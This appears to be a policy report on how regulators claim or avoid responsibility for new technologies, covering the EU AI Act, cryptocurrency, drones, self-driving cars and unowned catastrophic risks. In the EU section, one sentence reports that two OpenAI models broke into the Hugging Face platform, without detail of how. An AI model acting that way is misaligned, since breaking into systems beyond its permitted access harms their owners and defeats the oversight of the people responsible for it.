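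No disaster has yet tested this division of work, so the research on implementers supports only predictions. If a general-purpose model contributed to a serious harm, national ministers would probably blame the Commission, which would struggle to pass the blame back. The Commission could say that governments had given the AI Office too few staff, an argument similar to the one UN officials make after failed peacekeeping missions.

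There are early signs of this pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was also facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement. As a member of an EU institution, Benifei might have preferred to blame national governments, but the AI Office was the obvious implementer. However, a few complaints are weak evidence of the pattern, and Benifei's criticism may have been justified.

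If a high-risk system fails and causes harm after the rules apply, the predicted target of blame is the government responsible for supervising it, especially if that government never named an authority to do so. Before then, there are no high-risk rules to enforce, and the situation resembles the dispute over welfare. Governments could blame Brussels for postponing the rules, and the Commission could blame governments for being unprepared.

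Blame would be hardest to assign where the two levels' responsibilities meet. Suppose a bank refuses loans unfairly because of a tool it has built on a general-purpose model. The fault could lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises, or in the bank's changes to it, which a national authority would normally supervise. Each regulator could plausibly blame the other, and people might end up blaming "Europe" in general.

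All these predictions could fail for an AI disaster, because there would probably also be a well-known developer to blame. The European studies looked at how blame was divided among governments, EU institutions and the agents they relied on. With a developer involved, ministers and commissioners might agree that the company was at fault, but they could still disagree about which of them should have supervised it.

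Governments may be slow to name national authorities because parliaments are late in passing the necessary laws or because specialists are expensive, so the delay does not show that governments are avoiding blame. If the European research is right, missing the deadline is also a poor way to avoid blame, because people can easily identify a government that has broken an agreed rule.

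## Cryptocurrency, drones and autonomous vehicles

Cryptocurrencies, civilian drones and self-driving cars all reached the public within about ten years of one another, and each fitted badly into laws written for other things. Regulators had to decide what to do about them before anyone knew how much damage they would cause. Their choices can therefore be compared by which harms they accepted responsibility for, which they declined and in what words, and what later changed that division.

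### Regulators that advertised their role in cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, appeared in 2008. It let people pay each other over the internet without a bank, through a computer network that nobody owned. Its users were hard to identify, its payments crossed borders, and lawyers were unsure whether it was a currency, a financial product or neither. Regulators that feared blame therefore had good reason to leave it to someone else.

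Fahy, Douglas and van Erp (2021), in *Keeping up with cryptocurrencies*, examined how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission and New York State's Department of Financial Services responded to cryptocurrency. They collected 538 public statements about cryptocurrency from before March 2018 and analysed 351 of them closely. They compared the image each regulator presented with the one it had presented in the three years before it first mentioned cryptocurrency.

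All three regulators spoke about cryptocurrency often and to large audiences. Tweets made up 35 per cent of the Australian statements and 57 per cent of New York's. Each regulator presented its cryptocurrency work as a natural extension of what it already did, and began to describe itself as a supporter of innovation with a unique or world-leading approach.

New York made the strongest claim to supervise cryptocurrency businesses. Its regulator, known for being tough on Wall Street, said it was the obvious body to do so in the state and warned of a "virtual Wild West for narcotraffickers". From 2015 these businesses needed a "BitLicense" to operate there. When a federal banking regulator discussed offering them national charters, New York sued to stop it.

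The British and Australian regulators were more careful about their legal powers. The FCA said it could not regulate cryptocurrencies unless people used them as a financial product, and the Australian regulator took a similar view. But both set up "sandboxes", schemes in which young companies could test financial products on real customers under lighter or tailored rules. The FCA called its sandbox "a first for regulators worldwide".

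Fahy and colleagues partly attribute this to the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators had done little or nothing to supervise an earlier financial innovation, derivatives traded outside exchanges, and many people blamed them for what followed. The FCA and the New York department had both replaced bodies that were thought to have failed. Ignoring another strange financial product would have been dangerous for them, so fear of blame could itself have pushed them to get involved.

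Fear of blame does not explain the boasting because, as Fahy and colleagues point out, an agency that calls itself unique and highly successful raises expectations and becomes a bigger target if something goes wrong. They conclude that the regulators also saw an opportunity to improve their reputations, including with the technology start-ups that were entering finance. Fahy (2022), in *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation*, quotes Christopher Woolard, a former head of the FCA, on a start-up that had spent about six months and half a million pounds trying to work out how its idea should be regulated. Woolard thought firms expected the FCA to "smother" them in red tape, and he wanted to make the regulator more approachable.

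These findings are good evidence that regulators don't always avoid difficult new technologies, but weaker evidence that they are willing to own the risks. The British and Australian regulators took credit for helping innovative companies while telling the public that their powers were limited. Britain's FCA, for example, warned that it could not "mitigate every risk". In the earlier model's terms, these regulators gained some of the benefit of a new remit without accepting most of the blame that comes with it. New York took on more, but it also set limits, saying that it was "not regulating software development".

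The study also covers what regulators said, not how well they supervised, and infers their motives from context. All three regulators work in rich, English-speaking countries that wanted to attract financial technology companies. An agency whose government lacked that goal might have had less to gain.

### The SEC and the CFTC

Two federal agencies had the best claims to regulate cryptocurrency in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities such as shares, bonds and "investment contracts". Under a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Howey*, an investment contract is one in which people put money into an enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives based on commodities, and in 2015 it declared bitcoin a commodity.

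Under its chairs Jay Clayton and Gary Gensler, the SEC took the position that most digital tokens came under securities law, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC's Corporation Finance Staff says the offer and sale of "Meme Coins" ...* (2025). In spot markets, where people buy a commodity for immediate delivery, the CFTC can act only against fraud and manipulation, as the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher explains. Its powers are much wider if ordinary customers trade with borrowed money. A cryptocurrency exchange that sold only commodities for cash could therefore hold its customers' savings without any federal agency routinely checking that the savings were there.

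In February 2022 the CFTC's chair, Rostin Behnam, asked Congress for power over these spot markets and about $100 million a year to use it. That November FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges, collapsed with roughly $8 billion of customers' money missing, and Behnam asked Congress again. Gensler argued that the SEC already had enough authority, and in 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, for operating without registering.

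The SEC and the CFTC both wanted to regulate crypto exchanges even though FTX had just shown how badly one could fail. Simple blame avoidance predicts that they would have avoided the job. The CFTC, which is much smaller than the SEC, also stood to gain staff, money and standing.

The SEC narrowed its oversight of cryptocurrency after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. On 27 February it dropped its case against Coinbase, and its Division of Corporation Finance published the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*. Meme coins are tokens based on internet jokes, celebrities or current events, and people buy them mainly for fun or speculation. The division reasoned that buyers were not pooling their money in an enterprise and that prices depended on market sentiment, not on anyone's managerial work. The division concluded that typical meme coins were not securities, so securities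 law protected neither buyers nor holders.

The division added that "other federal or state agencies" might act against fraud, but did not name one. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) noted in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that it was still unclear who would oversee these coins. The CFTC could pursue some frauds, but no agency had a clear duty to make sellers disclose anything beforehand.

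The statement was an unusually frank disclaimer about what buyers were losing. It was also easy to reverse, because it had no legal force and did not cover ordinary securities that sellers labelled as meme coins.

In March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC signed a memorandum of understanding, and the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, complained that decades of "regulatory turf wars" had stifled innovation. A few days later the agencies issued a joint interpretation that sorted crypto assets into five classes. Paul, Weiss' *SEC and CFTC Release Interpretation on Application of Federal Securities Laws* (2026) lists them as digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins (which are meant to keep a steady value) and digital securities. Only digital securities and some stablecoins are securities in themselves. The interpretation explains how the SEC reads existing law and does not replace that law.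 The CFTC will apply its own statute consistently with the SEC's reading, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026).

Congress has not yet granted the missing power over spot markets. The CLARITY Act, which would give much of it to the CFTC, passed the House of Representatives in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). The bill will expire on 3 January 2027, according to Daodu's *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (2026). Two House Democrats have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*, 2026).

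The CFTC is taking comments until 14 December 2026 on a possible federal framework for spot trading. Its chair, Michael Selig, says that major exchanges already registered for derivatives may add spot cryptocurrencies, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026). The agency is thus trying to use its present powers to do part of what Behnam had asked Congress to authorize.

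Political direction explains the SEC's retreat better than blame avoidance does. There was a new president, but the statute had not changed and no evidence had emerged that the tokens were safer. Baker Donelson's *A Potential Turning Point in Crypto Regulation* (2026) also describes the joint interpretation as reflecting the Trump administration's support for the industry. President Trump had launched his own meme coin about six weeks before the SEC's statement. Officials might have feared trouble for calling such coins securities, though nothing in the statement shows that they had this fear.

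Industry influence could also explain how regulators behave, and cryptocurrency helps distinguish it from fear of blame. Many of the companies wanted a federal regulator that could reassure customers, and they preferred the CFTC. If the CFTC had mainly feared blame for another collapse like FTX's, it should have resisted the role. Instead, it asked for the role under a Democratic president and has continued to pursue it under a Republican one.

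### Drones: safety claimed, privacy declined

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asserted authority over drones early and interpreted its powers broadly. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam drone around the University of Virginia to make a promotional film, and the FAA fined him $10,000 for reckless flying. Pirker argued that a model aeroplane was not an "aircraft" under federal law. A judge agreed, but in November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board sided with the FAA.

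The Federal Aviation Administration claimed more authority over drones than Congress had given it. A 2012 law barred it from making new rules for model aircraft, but in December 2015 it ordered hobbyists to register their drones. A federal appeals court struck down the order in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December.

The FAA interpreted its mandate very differently when people asked it to protect privacy. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and more than 100 organizations and experts petitioned it for rules to protect people from drone surveillance. The FAA refused in November 2014, saying privacy was "not an immediate safety concern". When it proposed general rules for small commercial drones in February 2015, it said privacy was beyond their scope.

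EPIC sued twice without getting a ruling on whether the FAA should have acted. In 2016 an appeals court held that EPIC had challenged the refusal too late and the proposed rule too early. EPIC sued again over the final rule, and in 2018 the court found that the group had not shown the rule would injure any of its members.

Meanwhile, the FAA left privacy to others. A 2015 presidential memorandum told the Commerce Department to bring companies and campaigners together, and they produced voluntary guidelines a year later. States could pass privacy laws, but the FAA's control of the airspace limited what local governments could do. Newton, Massachusetts, banned drones from flying low over private property without the owner's permission, partly to protect privacy. In 2017 a federal court struck down the ban because it conflicted with the FAA's authority over flight, even though the FAA itself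 would not protect residents from aerial cameras.

The legal explanation for the refusal is reasonable, since aviation law is mainly about safety and the efficient use of airspace. But the FAA had not always treated privacy as off limits. In 2013 it required the operators of its six drone test sites to adopt privacy policies. The presidential memorandum cannot explain the refusal either, because it was issued three months later.

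The FAA's wish to protect its core work explains more of its decision not to regulate drone privacy than fear of blame does. Its staff know how to prevent collisions, and they were already behind on a deadline to fit drones into the national airspace. Deciding when a camera invades someone's privacy would have required different expertise and brought the agency into permanent disputes with photographers, police forces and homeowners. Wanting to avoid this is partly aversion to blame in a broad sense, but the FAA still accepted responsibility for preventing a drone from bringing down an airliner, which would cause a far worse scandal than a drone filming a back garden.

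### Who may stop a drone

The FAA can fine a pilot it identifies, but it is not equipped to stop a drone in flight. It succeeded in having drones treated as aircraft, which made them harder to stop legally, because destroying an aircraft is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Jamming a drone or taking over its controls can also break communications and computer hacking laws. A police officer who sees a drone hovering over a stadium may therefore have no lawful way to bring it down.

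Congress made exceptions in stages, giving powers first to the defence and energy departments and then, in 2018, to the departments of Justice and Homeland Security for certain buildings and events. State and local police had no such powers.

The gap became obvious in late 2024, when people in New Jersey reported mysterious lights in the sky for several weeks. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 seemed worth pursuing. Federal agencies eventually said the sightings were lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. State politicians accused federal agencies of telling them too little, while federal officials said their powers were limited and asked Congress to extend and widen them.

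Fear of blame may have encouraged those requests, since the agencies were already facing criticism and a new law would help them answer it. But they were asking for more responsibility, as the CFTC had after FTX, and they had also asked before the sightings began.

In December 2025 Congress allowed state and local police with federal training to disable threatening drones, and extended the federal government's own powers to do so to 2031. The matter had become urgent because the United States was to co-host the football World Cup the next summer.

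More bodies can now act against drones, so they have to avoid endangering each other's work. In February 2026 the FAA suddenly announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, then reopened it within hours. The transportation secretary blamed drones flown by Mexican drug cartels, but news reports described a dispute between the FAA and Pentagon and border officials over the use of an anti-drone laser near the airport. If those reports are right, each side was trying to protect the public from the danger it was responsible for. The FAA was worried that the laser might hit passenger aircraft, and the security agencies were worried about what a drone might carry across the border.

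### Cars that no longer had a driver

American law has long regulated the safety of vehicles and the conduct of drivers separately. Since 1966 the federal government has set safety standards for vehicles, a job now done by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the standards, and the agency can order a recall if it later finds a dangerous defect. States license drivers, write traffic laws and decide who may use the roads.

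Driving software falls on both sides of this division because it is part of the vehicle but does what the state used to test the driver for. In February 2016, NHTSA told Google that it would treat the company's software as the "driver" when interpreting some federal standards. That answered a legal question about where a vehicle's controls and displays had to be, but it did not assess how well the software drove. NHTSA had no standard for that, and state motor vehicle departments had examiners to test people but few engineers who could judge software.

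NHTSA relied on guidance. From 2017 it invited companies to publish "voluntary safety self-assessments", but it had no system for approving or rejecting them. Some states required permits, while others advertised how little they required. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had no testing permit. Arizona's governor then welcomed the cars to his state.

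On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, criticized Uber, the safety driver and Arizona's lack of oversight. It recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration make developers' safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but the agency kept them voluntary.

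The evidence for avoidance is stronger for autonomous vehicles than for drones or cryptocurrency. NHTSA had power over vehicle equipment, an official body had told it what was missing, and a death had drawn public attention to the danger. It still declined to judge in advance whether a car could drive itself. But there were reasons besides fear of blame. The statute requires standards to be objective, and there was no accepted test for the variety of situations on a public road. Companies had lobbied against binding rules. Political direction also played a part, although NHTSA started with voluntary guidance under Barack Obama and continued it under Donald Trump.

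NHTSA took on more responsibility in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. A company had to report a serious crash within a day if the system had been in use within the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA relied on investigative powers it already had, so it could have issued the order earlier. The order gave NHTSA a record of crashes it could be held accountable for, though it set no standard for driving. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days to report most serious crashes and exempting some minor ones.

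### Cruise and California's two regulators

California splits the regulation of driverless taxis between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, sell rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had objected because it had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. Eight days after the vote, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

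On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her underneath the car for about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and did not mention the dragging. The company later said it had tried to play them the full video, and a law firm it hired found that a poor internet connection might have kept them from seeing all of it. The DMV said it learned only from another government agency that the car had moved a second time. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented the facts. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit.

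Dividing the work among agencies had mixed effects. In August, each California regulator could treat part of the problem as the other's responsibility, and the commission approved an expansion that the DMV cut back within days. In October, the overlap helped because a company that had left one agency with an incomplete account could not control what that agency heard from another. A single regulator might have taken longer to learn what was missing.

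Cruise bore most of the penalties. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company later paid $112,500 to settle the commission's case, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The regulators were criticized, but they had a company to blame and permits to suspend. That may have made owning the risk safer for the DMV than under the earlier model, because the agency could show it had acted within weeks.

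NHTSA has since extended its reach through recalls. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where the school district counted at least 19 cases. Passing a stopped school bus is a driving offence under state law, but NHTSA investigated it as a possible vehicle defect, and in December Waymo recalled its software. The states have had to adapt too. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the company instead.

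Current federal policy mostly removes obstacles to cars without human controls. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise standards that assume a driver needs windscreen wipers or a gear display. It also promised faster exemptions, which cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. These changes concern a driverless car's equipment and don't specify how well it must drive before it carries passengers. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from February 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case, as the RAF did for the Nimrod. It would also limit states' power to set their own requirements. If NHTSA only collected the safety cases, it would take little responsibility for the risk.

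### Which harms found an owner

If regulators simply preferred frequent, familiar harms, they should have claimed the common ones in these cases and left the rare ones alone. The record is less tidy:

| Harm | Frequency | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on meme coins | Common | The SEC declined in 2025 |
| Collapse of a large cryptocurrency exchange | Rare and severe | The SEC claimed it; the CFTC asked Congress for power |
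| Spying by drones | Probably common | The FAA declined |
| A drone hitting an airliner | Rare and severe | The FAA claimed it |
| Attack by a hostile drone | Rare and severe | Security agencies asked Congress for power |
| Dangerous driving by software | Rare at first | NHTSA relied on voluntary guidance, then reports and recalls |

Agencies sought responsibility for three rare harms and declined it for two common ones, so how often a harm occurs is a poor predictor of their response. A better predictor is whether the harm resembles one they already handle. A collapsing cryptocurrency exchange resembles a failing broker, a drone near a runway resembles any other aircraft in the wrong place, and a drone carrying explosives is a new version of a bomb. In each case, an agency already had people trained to prevent something similar and would have looked negligent if it had refused responsibility.

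The FAA and NHTSA were most reluctant to take on tasks that required unfamiliar expertise. The FAA's aviation engineers knew little about privacy, and NHTSA, which tested brakes and seat belts, had little experience assessing drivers. This roughly fits Wilson's account of autonomy, which can explain the reluctance even if officials were not thinking about blame. Meme coins are an exception, because the SEC had decades of experience with speculative investments and had claimed jurisdiction over most tokens until the administration changed.

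Six harms from three technologies are too few to establish a pattern, and the frequencies are rough judgments. Almost all the agencies are American, and the comparison leaves out harms that no agency discussed. Even the rare harms in the table had precedents that officials could learn from, whereas the first driverless cars had none. NHTSA took more responsibility for the risk from driverless cars as crash reports accumulated, but an agency could not learn gradually in this way if the first accident were a catastrophe.

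## Catastrophic risks that had no owner until one was named

Some dangers are too rare for any agency to learn about them from a run of smaller accidents, as NHTSA did with driverless cars. Scientists may understand such a danger well while no public body has the job of preventing or preparing for it. Asteroid impacts, severe space weather and volcanic ash were orphan risks of roughly this kind until governments found owners for them. A worldwide crop failure after a large loss of sunlight still seems to have no owner anywhere, and it is a useful comparison because the other three cases alone could give too hopeful an impression.

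### Asteroid impacts

By the early 1990s astronomers knew that large asteroids had hit the Earth and that others crossed its orbit, but they had found only a small share of these. NASA employed planetary scientists, the US Air Force had telescopes for tracking satellites, and FEMA would have had to help after an impact, but none of these agencies had a duty to search for asteroids. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across within ten years, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* recounts. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that NASA was close to this goal by 2009.

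Congress set a harder goal in 2005, when the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act gave NASA 15 years to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. The Act also gave NASA the legal purpose of warning of asteroid hazards and reducing them. An object near that size could destroy a city. In June 2020 an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide passed closer than the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. If it had hit, it would have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

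The 2005 law made NASA the owner but gave it no money for the search, which stalled for years as a result, as Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, explains. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not afford to start a new programme. Its asteroid budget was only $4 million in 2010, but reached $20.4 million in 2012, $40 million in 2014 and $50 million in 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA creates Planetary Defense Coordination Office. Why now?*

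In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. The explosion probably helped NASA's budget for finding asteroids to double by 2014, but spending had already grown fivefold in the two years before it. In 2010 President Obama had made a crewed visit to an asteroid one of NASA's goals, which gave the agency another reason to look for asteroids.

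In 2014 NASA's inspector general found that one official was managing a loose collection of research projects. Astronomers had by then found about 24 per cent of the objects covered by the 2005 law. The audit recommended a formal programme, and officials used that recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. *Our response to the NASA Planetary Defense Office* (2016), a statement by the campaign group B612 Foundation, also credits the audit and adds that the office's charter contained many things the group had been requesting for 14 years.

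By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, in the first test of a way to deflect an asteroid. NASA must now alert the rest of the government if an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. It did so in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4, and further observations in February reduced the estimated chance of an impact almost to zero.

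Even so, NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin, and in May 2025 the planetary defence office had only one full-time civil servant. A shortage of money also delayed NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find most of the remaining objects. Its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its launch slipped from 2026 to 2028. The telescope may not reach the 90 per cent goal until about 2040, 12 years after launch.

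Because the 2005 law set a percentage and a date, auditors and legislators could easily see how far behind NASA was. After NASA missed the deadline, Congress demanded annual progress reports and told it to prioritize the telescope. Congress blamed NASA only mildly for missing half of a legal target, perhaps because nobody had been hurt and Congress itself had not provided the money.

### Severe space weather

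Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive electric currents through long power lines. These currents can damage transformers. *Space Weather* (Lipiec and Humphreys, 2022) describes a storm in 1859 that disrupted telegraphs and another in 1989 that left Quebec without power for nine hours. A storm like the one in 1859 might do far more damage today, though nobody knows how much.

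In the United States, many public bodies worked on parts of the space weather problem, but none was responsible for all of it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) makes forecasts for civilians, and the Defense Department makes its own for military operations. NASA and the National Science Foundation carry out or fund research, while the US Geological Survey measures changes in Earth's magnetic field. The Department of Homeland Security passes on warnings, and the Energy Department would coordinate recovery if the power grid failed.

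A council of these agencies began coordinating the work in 1995. In 2010 Congress gave the job to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and an executive order in 2016 assigned roles to each department. In 2020 Congress put many of these roles into law with a bill that had taken five years to pass, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five Years in the Making, Space Weather Bill Finally Clears Congress*.

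The U.S. Congress's *PROSWIFT Act* (2020), which covers space weather, declares "clear roles and accountability" to be critical. It assigns roles to six bodies, keeps the White House office as coordinator and creates an advisory group of academics, companies and users of forecasts. But the coordinator runs neither satellites nor power lines. If a solar storm blacked out several states, people would still struggle to tell which body had failed.

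None of those six bodies is responsible for the power grid, although the grid comes first in the Act's list of things a storm could affect. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already regulated the grid, and in 2013 it ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-funded body that drafts reliability rules, to write standards for solar storms. Grid operators now need procedures for these storms and must assess how a storm of a severity expected about once a century would affect their equipment. So the part of the risk most likely to cause a public scandal had a fairly clear owner seven years before the Act.

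Federal agencies allocated nearly $350 million to space weather in the 2019 financial year, including $264 million from NASA. The PROSWIFT Act assigned tasks but did not itself fund them. Budgets from before and after the Act are difficult to compare because the spending is divided among the agencies' ordinary science and forecasting programmes.

In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades reached the Earth. NOAA had warned grid operators, and no major blackout followed, but the storm was weaker than the one in 1989. In September 2025 the United States launched a new NOAA satellite to monitor the stream of particles from the Sun. NOAA had been planning the satellite before the Act passed, so the launch was only partly due to the Act.

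### Volcanic ash

British officials had good reason to know that volcanic ash could stop aircraft engines. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines in an ash cloud near Jakarta and fell more than 20,000 feet before the pilot could restart them. *A history of ash and aviation*, a page by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, explains that international guidance told airlines to avoid ash at any concentration. But if ash from Iceland spread across Europe, following that guidance would mean grounding almost every flight. Nobody had established how much ash an engine could safely tolerate.

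Britain's national risk assessment is a classified ranking of emergencies the country might face in the next five years. It included the risk of natural disasters disrupting aviation until 2009, when officials removed it despite warnings from earth scientists, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards Europe in April 2010.

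The Department for Transport and the government's emergency committee, COBR, led the response. The Met Office, the national weather service, predicted where the ash would go, and the air traffic control company NATS refused to clear flights through it. Airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights across Europe, affecting some 10 million people. Less than a week after flights stopped, the Civil Aviation Authority persuaded engine manufacturers to agree on the first safety limit for ash concentration, and British flights resumed on 20 April. By 17 May the permitted concentration was 20 times higher than at the start of the crisis, according to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010).

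Afterwards nobody wanted responsibility for the lack of preparation. When a Commons committee asked Lord Adonis, Transport Secretary during the eruption, why Britain had been so unready, he said the question was one for the Civil Aviation Authority, SASIG (2010) reports. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, also thought the authority should have alerted the Cabinet Office. But Miller could not find anyone who admitted responsibility for taking the risk off the list, according to Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011).

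The UK government assigned the risk without a new statute. Its *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) shows that it added severe space weather and two kinds of volcanic eruption to the public version of its list of risks. One was an ash-rich eruption like that of 2010. The other was a gas-rich eruption like that of Laki in 1783–84, which could harm health and farming as well as transport. The University of Edinburgh's *Operational and Strategic Policy Formation Related to Volcanic Hazards in North-Western Europe* notes that the register placed a Laki-type eruption among its highest priorities.

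The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists a lead department for each type of emergency. For volcanic eruptions, it makes the Met Office responsible for identifying the risk and the Department for Transport responsible for everything else, from assessment to recovery. But this entry covers only eruptions "resulting in disrupted air traffic". The environment department would presumably deal with polluted air from a Laki-type eruption in England, under a separate entry. Putting the Department for Transport in charge suits the air traffic disruption Britain had recently experienced better than the more severe Laki-type eruption it had ranked so highly as a risk.

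The change in spending is hard to measure because several bodies share the work and charges to airlines pay for part of it. When Covid-19 reduced flying, the Met Office lost expected income from these charges and did not renew the contract for its ash-monitoring aircraft. The minister explaining this decision pointed to new ground sensors and better satellite data (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*).

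British airspace stayed open when ash drifted over in July 2019, according to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research. In *Volcanic eruptions* (2025), the Department for Transport expects a repeat of the 2010 eruption to cause less disruption because of the new safety limits. It also cites an estimate that ash has a 20 per cent chance of reaching northern Europe in any ten-year period, so the plans may be properly tested before long.

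### Crop failure after a loss of sunlight

Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war, or particles from a huge volcanic eruption, could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world for several years. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, western Europe had a cold, wet summer and widespread crop failures. A study led by Yuning Shi, reported by ScienceBlog, modelled six nuclear wars of different sizes. Annual maize production fell by 7 per cent in the smallest and 80 per cent in the largest. These figures depend on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists still dispute.

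Preparation could save many lives even in the worst of these cases. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* models the case with the most soot and argues that countries could reduce the famine by changing what they produce and continuing to trade. Governments would have to agree on trade rules beforehand, because each would be tempted to close its borders when food ran short. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, Jehn wants governments to agree on these rules, include such events in national risk assessments, and pay for trials of foods that need little sunlight.

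Agriculture ministries or emergency agencies could take on this work, but no government appears to have publicly made one responsible for it. Britain's environment department leads on disruption to England's food supply, but that entry is under a heading about critical sectors, which mentions cyber attacks, software failures and broken supply chains but not failed harvests abroad. In New Zealand, a researcher quoted by the University of Otago said in 2023 that his team was "not aware of any plan for this kind of global catastrophe". *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023), by the non-governmental group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, proposed that Argentina prepare through its existing disaster system. The United States has come a little closer with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires planning for catastrophes in general.

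Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency is responsible for a related risk. It stores several months' worth of grain in case war or some other crisis interrupts supplies. The grain would help at first, but it would not make up for several years of poor harvests. Some governments may have secret plans, so the lack of a publicly named owner does not prove that nobody is working on the problem.

### What prompted governments to act

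| Risk | What came before the assignment | How the government assigned it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Scientific advocacy, then a small impact and a critical audit | Goals set by Congress in 1998 and 2005; a NASA office in 2016 | NASA |
| Severe space weather | Damaging storms decades earlier and long scientific advocacy | Executive orders, then the PROSWIFT Act of 2020 | Shared, with a White House coordinator |
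| Volcanic ash | A severe disruption in 2010 | National Risk Register and a list of lead departments | Department for Transport |
| Global crop failure | Scientific advocacy | None known | None known |

Britain put volcanic ash on its public risk register within two years of the 2010 eruption, whereas the PROSWIFT Act came 31 years after the Quebec blackout. A risk seems to get an owner fastest after it has happened, at least when it hurts large companies and strands voters abroad. But Britain added severe space weather to the same register in 2012 without a recent disaster. The Commons committee had examined it alongside volcanic ash, and government scientists were already working on it, so the ash emergency may have drawn attention to space weather.

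Scientific advocacy worked for asteroids even though no one had died, but it has not yet worked for crop failure. One reason may be that looking for asteroids suits a space agency. NASA already had the specialists, and the work adds to a catalogue every year and occasionally leads to a spectacular mission. According to a Pew survey cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General, six in ten Americans think monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for the agency. An agriculture ministry that planned for nuclear winter would be doing unfamiliar work with few visible results. It would also have to discuss nuclear war, which is the responsibility of more powerful departments.

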